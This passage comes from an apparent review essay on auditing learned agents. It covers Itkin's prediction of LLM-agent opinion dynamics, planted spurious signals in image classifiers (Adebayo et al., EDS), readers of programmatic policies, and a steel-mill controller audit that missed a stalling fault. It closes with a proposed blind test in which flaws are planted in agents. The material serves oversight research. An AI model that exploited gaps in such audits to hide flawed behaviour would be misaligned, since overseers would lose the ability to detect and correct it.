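A feature's measured value also depends on what else is in the set. In a harder test, the groups had new questions and were arranged in grids with only positive links. The formula using neighbours' opinions had a group error 0.024 lower than the one using the global average, but the interval included zero (−0.006 to 0.056). When Itkin added 15 features describing the questions and the agents' personas to both formulas, the difference was 0.031 and the interval excluded zero (0.004 to 0.061).

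### Predicting one agent and predicting the group

A formula that predicts individual agents better doesn't always reproduce the group better. The clearest example is Llama agents discussing matters of opinion in the grid test.

| Feature set | Log loss for single agents | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| Group average | 0.183 | 0.421 |
| Neighbours' opinions | 0.145 | 0.531 |

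The order is exactly reversed. Itkin chose this case after seeing the results because it shows the reversal so clearly. In 14 of the 16 combinations, including neighbours' opinions reduced the group error at least slightly. An improved forecast can still be poor. For Qwen agents on questions with a correct answer, the group error was about 0.49 with neighbours' opinions included, which corresponds to about eight of the 32 agents being on the wrong side.

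The reason is that the formula always receives the real opinions from the previous round when Itkin measures log loss, but receives its own output when it runs alone. A slight bias towards "agree" in one round therefore gives agents more neighbours who agree in the next. The same problem led VIPER to collect states from the tree's own games.

Itkin also gives a mathematical bound. Let D be the formula's expected log loss above the lowest achievable value, summed over all agents and rounds, plus a term for correlations between agents that the formula ignores. The formula's error in the expected value of any group quantity is then at most

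(range of the quantity) × √(D/2).

With 32 agents and eight rounds, there are 256 updates. If the formula's loss is only 0.01 per update, D is at least 2.56, and the bound for the average opinion is 2 × √1.28, or about 2.3. The error can't exceed 2, so this bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the loss per update would have to be below 0.00002. These figures are not in the paper. Good predictions of single agents therefore can't replace a direct test of the group.

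### The six trajectory studies

The first of the paper's six studies uses the public data. Itkin generated new runs for the other five, and in those the comparison for neighbours adds their counts and opinions together.

| Study | Complete runs | Agents per tested group | Rounds | Effect of adding features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 9,455 | 32 | 8 | Neighbours' opinions improve predictions of agents and, on new questions, of groups |
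| Group sizes | 430 | 16 to 128 | 3 | No clear group gain from neighbours |
| Longer runs | 192 | 16 or 64 | up to 12 | No consistent gain from neighbours |
| 20 new statements | 479 | 16 or 64 | up to 6 | With formulas fitted on older statements, past rounds help predict single agents but make group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen |
| Two further models | 120 | 16 | up to 6 | With formulas fitted to each statement, neighbours help predict single Qwen Max agents, with no clear group gain |
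| 24 further statements | 192 | 16 or 64 | 6 | Past rounds clearly improve group forecasts only for Qwen, and only after three observed rounds |

The strong result for neighbours thus comes mainly from the public data. Part of the difference may be due to logs with too little variation. In the study of group sizes, nine of the 23 usable combinations of model and question had training data in which every agent gave the same answer in every predicted round. For those nine, all the formulas reduce to the same constant, so comparing their features is pointless.

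Itkin fixed the last study's formulas and comparisons before collecting its data. In that study, the opposite effects of past rounds on Gemma and Qwen did not reappear in forecasts from the starting opinions. An auditor who compares many feature sets on one log should therefore expect some apparent gains to disappear on the next log.

The last study also tested a very simple model that uses three rounds of data to estimate how likely an agent is to agree next, given whether it agrees now. It doesn't use other agents' opinions. For Qwen, its squared error was 0.0135, while the formula with neighbours' opinions, adjusted to the same three rounds, had an error of 0.144, more than ten times as much. The simple model had an advantage because all its numbers came from the group it was predicting, while the larger formula kept weights from older statements. Its lower error therefore doesn't show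 that Qwen agents ignore their neighbours, even though a program extracted this way would suggest that they do.

### Past opinions as a proxy

In Itkin's own experiments, an agent's prompt contains opinions and messages from the latest round only. Opinions from earlier rounds can't affect the agent directly, yet adding them improved predictions of single agents in several comparisons, so they must be proxies for something else. Itkin points out that reducing messages to plus or minus one discards information, which can make older opinions useful for prediction. Older opinions may also compensate for the formula's simple form, as race could in ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS. Someone who read the weights as a description of the agent would wrongly conclude that it remembers earlier rounds.

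Some of those weights are also arbitrary. These formulas were fitted to three-round runs, and where no earlier opinion existed, Itkin filled in the agent's first one. The feature "opinion two rounds ago" was therefore identical to "first opinion" throughout the training data. Adding any number to one feature's weight and subtracting it from the other's changes no predictions on that data. From the fourth round on, the two features can differ, so formulas that fit the training data equally well may make different predictions. Training on longer runs can separate the two features.

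### Changing the text of the messages

All of Itkin's formulas ignore what the agents write to each other. To test whether the text matters, Itkin took 152 situations from recorded runs and made a second version of each, replacing every message with either "I agree with the statement" or "I disagree with the statement". The opinions, links and personas stayed the same, so both versions have the same value for every feature in the table above. Gemma and Qwen then responded once to each version.

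Gemma agreed 10.5 percentage points more often when the messages were bare (adjusted interval 3.9 to 17.1), while Qwen agreed equally often with both kinds of message. The models' word choice is partly random, but the difference between Gemma's two rates shows that its behaviour depends on something outside the vocabulary. The intervention test therefore produced within-cell disagreement.

The text's effect on Gemma was 21 points in situations taken from Qwen's runs and zero in situations from Gemma's own runs, so an auditor who tested Gemma only on its own runs would have missed it. The test also changed the content, style and length of the messages together, so it doesn't identify the missing predicate.

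Comparing feature sets could not have led to this finding, because none of them included message text. Such a comparison can rank only the features included. Even if the last addition brings no improvement, an omitted feature may matter more than all the others. Itkin could test the text because the prompts obviously contained it.

In cart-pole, the fixed vocabulary lacks only precision, because its bins divide the same four numbers that the networks receive. With enough data, narrower bins would eventually separate any two states that a cart-pole agent treats differently. Dividing "agree" and "disagree" more finely would not help in the same way, because it cannot recover what an agent wrote.

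## Planted flaws and the auditor's own assumptions

Auditors often have nothing like Itkin's prompts to remind them of what they left out, so their vocabulary reflects what they already believe about the agent. An audit can then confirm that belief in four steps.

1. The auditor lists the quantities that seem to matter.
2. The extracted program mentions only those quantities.
3. The program reads sensibly, because every test in it concerns something the auditor considers relevant.
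4. The auditor concludes that the list was right.

Only the second step is a matter of logic. The others are claims about people and need evidence. For example, the third can fail because a sensible list of predicates can still produce a strange program, as when the Pong tree tested the distance between the paddles. Sreedharan and colleagues had a similar loop in mind when they cited confirmation bias as a reason to attach explanatory confidence to explanations.

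Logic does determine how much the auditor *should* learn from the program. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the warehouse robot ignores obstacles on red tiles. With "obstacle ahead" as the only predicate, a sound robot and a flawed one both produce the program "stop at obstacles", so reading it should leave the auditor's estimate at 10%. But the program's fidelity is 100% for the sound robot and 99.8% for the flawed one, so an auditor who also sees a fidelity of 99.8% should become slightly more worried.

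### Image classifiers with a planted signal

To find out whether people notice a flaw they don't expect, researchers need models whose flaws they know and the participants don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by planting flaws in image classifiers, not agents. One classifier estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children before puberty, and the network learned to choose "pre-puberty" whenever it saw the tag. In other versions, the planted signal was vertical stripes or a blurred background. They also ran experiments on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

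To check that a network had learned the flaw, they added the signal to images it had put in other categories and measured the share that moved to the target category. A network counted as flawed if the share was above 85%, and as clean if it was below 10% for every signal and category. This is an intervention test, so it works only if someone thinks of adding the signal.

The researchers then tried three kinds of explanation:

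- Importance maps like those of the Pong agents, made with four different methods.
- Concept scores, from a method called TCAV. The user collects example images of a concept, and TCAV measures how strongly a category depends on it. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist.
- Rankings of the training images by their influence on a particular prediction.

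They compared importance maps using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays. An "ideal map" highlights only the planted signal.

| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
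| Flawed model's map and the ideal map, on images with the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Flawed and clean models' maps, on images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Flawed and clean models' maps, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Clean model's map and the ideal map, on images with the signal | 0.46–0.61 | – |

A user who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will see it highlighted. For the blur, the maps were a poor match even on blurred images. (An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

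The last row shows the false alarms, in which the clean model's maps highlight the tag even though the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps matched the ideal map more closely for the clean model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it.

The second row represents a user who doesn't know about the signal and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the flaw here, but their numbers are less clear. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the flawed model's maps did look different from the clean model's. Two clean models might differ just as much, but the paper doesn't compare two clean models. In practice, the user would also have no second model for comparison.

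Concept scores are the closest of the three to an extracted program, because the user has to supply the list of concepts. When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed the flaw, and clean models caused no false alarms. The blur was hard to detect even when they tested for it. When they tested only the six regions of the hand, they found no statistically significant difference between the scores of flawed and clean models, so a user who had listed only those regions would have seen a plausible chart of bones and joints.

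Letting an algorithm propose the concepts helped little. ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats the segments as concepts, separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. Rankings of training images put many tagged images near the top, but only if the user asked about a tagged image.

### Warned and unwarned users

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible planted signals, but not the others. The table shows the median answers.

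| Explanation shown | Flawed model, unwarned | Flawed model, warned | Clean model, unwarned | Clean model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

No unwarned group rejected the flawed model. Among warned participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Unwarned participants gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. Unwarned participants who saw maps or concept scores also rated it a point below the clean model, so they seem to have had some doubts about it.

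The requirement that someone list the right concept carries over to audits of agents, since it follows from how the method works. The similarity scores don't carry over, because an extracted program isn't a picture. The results about people may, but that needs testing. A program's claims are more precise than a map's, which could make readers either more alert or more trusting. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier research in which people struggled to find a linear model's mistakes even though they could read its coefficients, so being able to read a model evidently isn't enough.

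An auditor can put the agent into new situations and look for within-cell disagreement, whereas these participants could only look at what the researchers showed them.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

If users miss the flaw, the explanations may still contain traces of it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the user with a trained classifier.

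They first objected to the similarity measures. In a toy example, they made importance maps out of noise and compared them with ideal maps. The noise maps scored 0.965, although they contained no information about the model. Adebayo and colleagues had reported similarities near zero for random images, so the score probably depends heavily on how one prepares the images.

The replacement works as follows.

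1. Plant a signal in a set of images. Train 100 models that rely on it and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model is flawed.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. The researchers used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image.

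| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance map | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the flawed models could be identified almost perfectly from their importance maps, even when the images had no planted signal and belonged to an unrelated category. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in those maps that a person could use, though they didn't test people. Extracted concepts did worst, probably in part because a short list of concepts can hold fewer traces of a flaw than a whole map.

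The signals that the paper calls unknown are unknown only in that nobody tells the classifier where to look. The classifier learns from the explanations of 140 models labelled as flawed or clean, and the researchers train a new classifier for each signal. An auditor with a single agent and an unknown flaw has no such examples. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognizes models that rely on noise.

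Cardozo and colleagues didn't study programs, but someone could apply their method to programs extracted from flawed and sound agents. For the warehouse robot with "obstacle ahead" as the only predicate, the score would have to be 0.5, because flawed and sound robots produce the same program. If the vocabulary also included "near loading bay", the flawed robots' programs could differ from the others. A score above 0.5 would then show that the programs contain some evidence of the flaw even without a predicate for floor colour, but not that a reader could interpret that evidence correctly.

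### What studies of program readers measured

Two studies asked people to read programs that control agents. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) introduced INTERPRETER, which turns a trained agent into a short Python program. They showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four Pong policies, each made by a different method, including a set of polynomial equations and a list of rules. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see the importance of each input, how well they could follow the policy's use of it, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER scored best on all four.

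These ratings can't show whether a reader would notice an omission. The instructions also said that participants didn't have to read the policies carefully and only needed to understand the principle of each. The question about trust came closest to an audit, since it asked whether one could check that the policy picks the right action for the right reasons, but someone can feel able to check this without doing it. The paper prints an INTERPRETER program for Pong that uses the opponent's height in one of its six tests. The researchers could have asked participants whether anything in the programs looked wrong and counted how many pointed to that test.

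In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. Elsewhere in the paper, Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that if the list of objects leaves out the oxygen bar, the agent can't learn to base decisions on it. An agent trained on the screen image can still use the bar, but the program extracted from that agent can't refer to it. A reader who knows that submarines need air might notice the omission, so Seaquest is a good game for testing whether people do.

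Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, tested understanding more directly. Sixty people read programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game, and 33 others read programs for Karel, a simulated robot used to teach programming. Participants rated how interpretable each program was, then chose which of several videos showed what the program does.

| Program | Rating (1 to 5) | Chose the right video |
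|---|---|---|
| Karel, StairClimber | 4.3 | 75% |
| Karel, Maze | 4.0 | 69% |
| Karel, Seeder | 2.5 | 66% |
| Karel, FourCorners | 2.9 | 56% |
| Karel, TopOff | 3.1 | 31% |
| MicroRTS, two original programs | 3.9 and 3.9 | 56% and 59% |
| MicroRTS, the same two with useless code added | 3.4 and 3.2 | 49% and 40% |

Even short programs were often hard to follow. Ratings were also an unreliable guide to understanding. Seeder had the lowest rating, but two thirds of the participants chose the right video, and some of them said they could easily rule out the other options. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that collect only ratings.

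The study couldn't test omissions, because an algorithm had written these programs to control the agents directly, so each program was the complete policy. The useless code that Bashir and colleagues added is almost the opposite of an omission, because the text mentions something that makes no difference to the behaviour. To test omissions with the same design, one could extract a program from a flawed agent, show readers videos of that agent and a sound one, and ask which of them the program describes. If the program fits both, the right answer is that one can't tell, and the test would measure how many readers choose the sound agent.

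Bashir and colleagues also propose an automatic substitute for human readers. One language model describes a program in ordinary words, a second rebuilds the program from the description, and the score measures how similarly the two programs behave. The score's correlation with people's ratings was 0.45 for Karel and 0.28 for MicroRTS. Since the score compares a program only with its reconstruction, it can't detect what the program leaves out about the agent.

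### 174 controllers without an error

An auditor's assumptions also determine which properties the auditor checks. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs for hot steel rolling, in which a mill presses a heated slab thinner over several passes. A controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness in each pass, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. As in the study by Bashir and colleagues, these programs are the policies themselves and were not extracted from a network.

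The researchers audited 174 controllers against 11 properties, including that the mill must never roll a slab thinner than its target. The software proves a property for all permitted inputs where it can, and otherwise tries 207 test inputs. It proved the three safety properties for every controller and reported no error for any of them. It did report a less serious finding for 92 controllers, which never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs.

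The best controller nevertheless got stuck in five of 42 new scenarios. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. The largest reduction allowed at that point was 3.4 mm, less than the 3.400015 mm remaining, so the controller didn't start its finishing pass. It requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the episode ended.

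No listed property required the controller to make progress, so a slab that never gets thinner satisfies the rule against rolling it too thin. Siboni and colleagues point out that the audit would have caught the fault with one more line requiring the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever that much remains and the mill allows it.

Although the 2 mm target lies outside the audited range of 5 to 15 mm, the fault also occurs inside that range, so the problem is the list rather than the range. The paper reports that with a target of 5 mm and a slab of 7.05 mm, the same controller requests 0.7 mm, which the simulator would also ignore. A larger vocabulary would not have helped, because the audit software already had access to every quantity in the missing rule.

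The audit software had faults of its own. An earlier version "proved" for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. The best controller violates this property, since it requests 2 mm for a slab of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm for one of 7.05 mm. The software had kept using outdated values for code it couldn't translate. The proof of another property succeeded for all 174 controllers because it compared a formula with itself, and after the correction it succeeded for 98. Siboni and colleagues found these faults by running the audit on the whole collection. A clean report on a single controller might not have made anyone suspicious.

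### A blind test for audits of agents

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong flaw without expecting it, so audits can reveal flaws that auditors don't anticipate. But one success doesn't show how often auditors miss flaws, because nobody knows how many there were to find. A blind test can measure the miss rate by having one team plant flaws in agents and another audit the agents without knowing about the flaws. The study by Adebayo and colleagues was blind in this sense, but its participants judged image classifiers from explanations the researchers had prepared.

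1. The first team trains 20 agents for the same task and plants a different flaw in each of ten. To make a robot ignore obstacles on red tiles, for example, the simulator could let it drive through such obstacles without a penalty during training.
2. The team checks each flaw with an intervention test. If it turns the tile red in states where the robot stops for an obstacle, the flawed robot should drive on in at least 85% of them, and a clean one in less than 10%.
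3. The second team chooses a vocabulary, extracts a program from each agent and reports which agents are flawed and what triggers each flaw. It doesn't know how many are flawed.
4. A third team does the same with recordings and the simulator but without extracted programs.

The clean agents are needed to count false alarms. The third team shows whether the programs helped, since auditors might find as many flaws, or more, by watching the agents. Someone guessing at random has about a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 of the 20 agents correctly. Naming the trigger by luck is much harder, so a correct answer there should count for more.

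If the auditors choose the vocabulary, the test measures how often their own assumptions exclude a flaw. If the first team chooses it and deliberately leaves out the triggers, the test measures whether auditors can tell that something is missing, for example from within-cell disagreement. Some of the flaws should depend on quantities that the vocabulary includes. If auditors miss those too, the problem is in how they read the programs or how the programs were fitted.

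Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because the people who plant them probably share most of the auditors' ideas about what could go wrong. The people planting flaws can reduce this problem by drawing the triggers at random from a list of everything the simulator can vary.

The test could also measure the confirmation loop directly. The auditors would estimate the probability that an agent is sound before and after reading its program. If a flawed agent and a sound one produce the same program, reading it gives no reason to change the estimate, so the size of any increase measures how much unjustified reassurance the auditors took from it.
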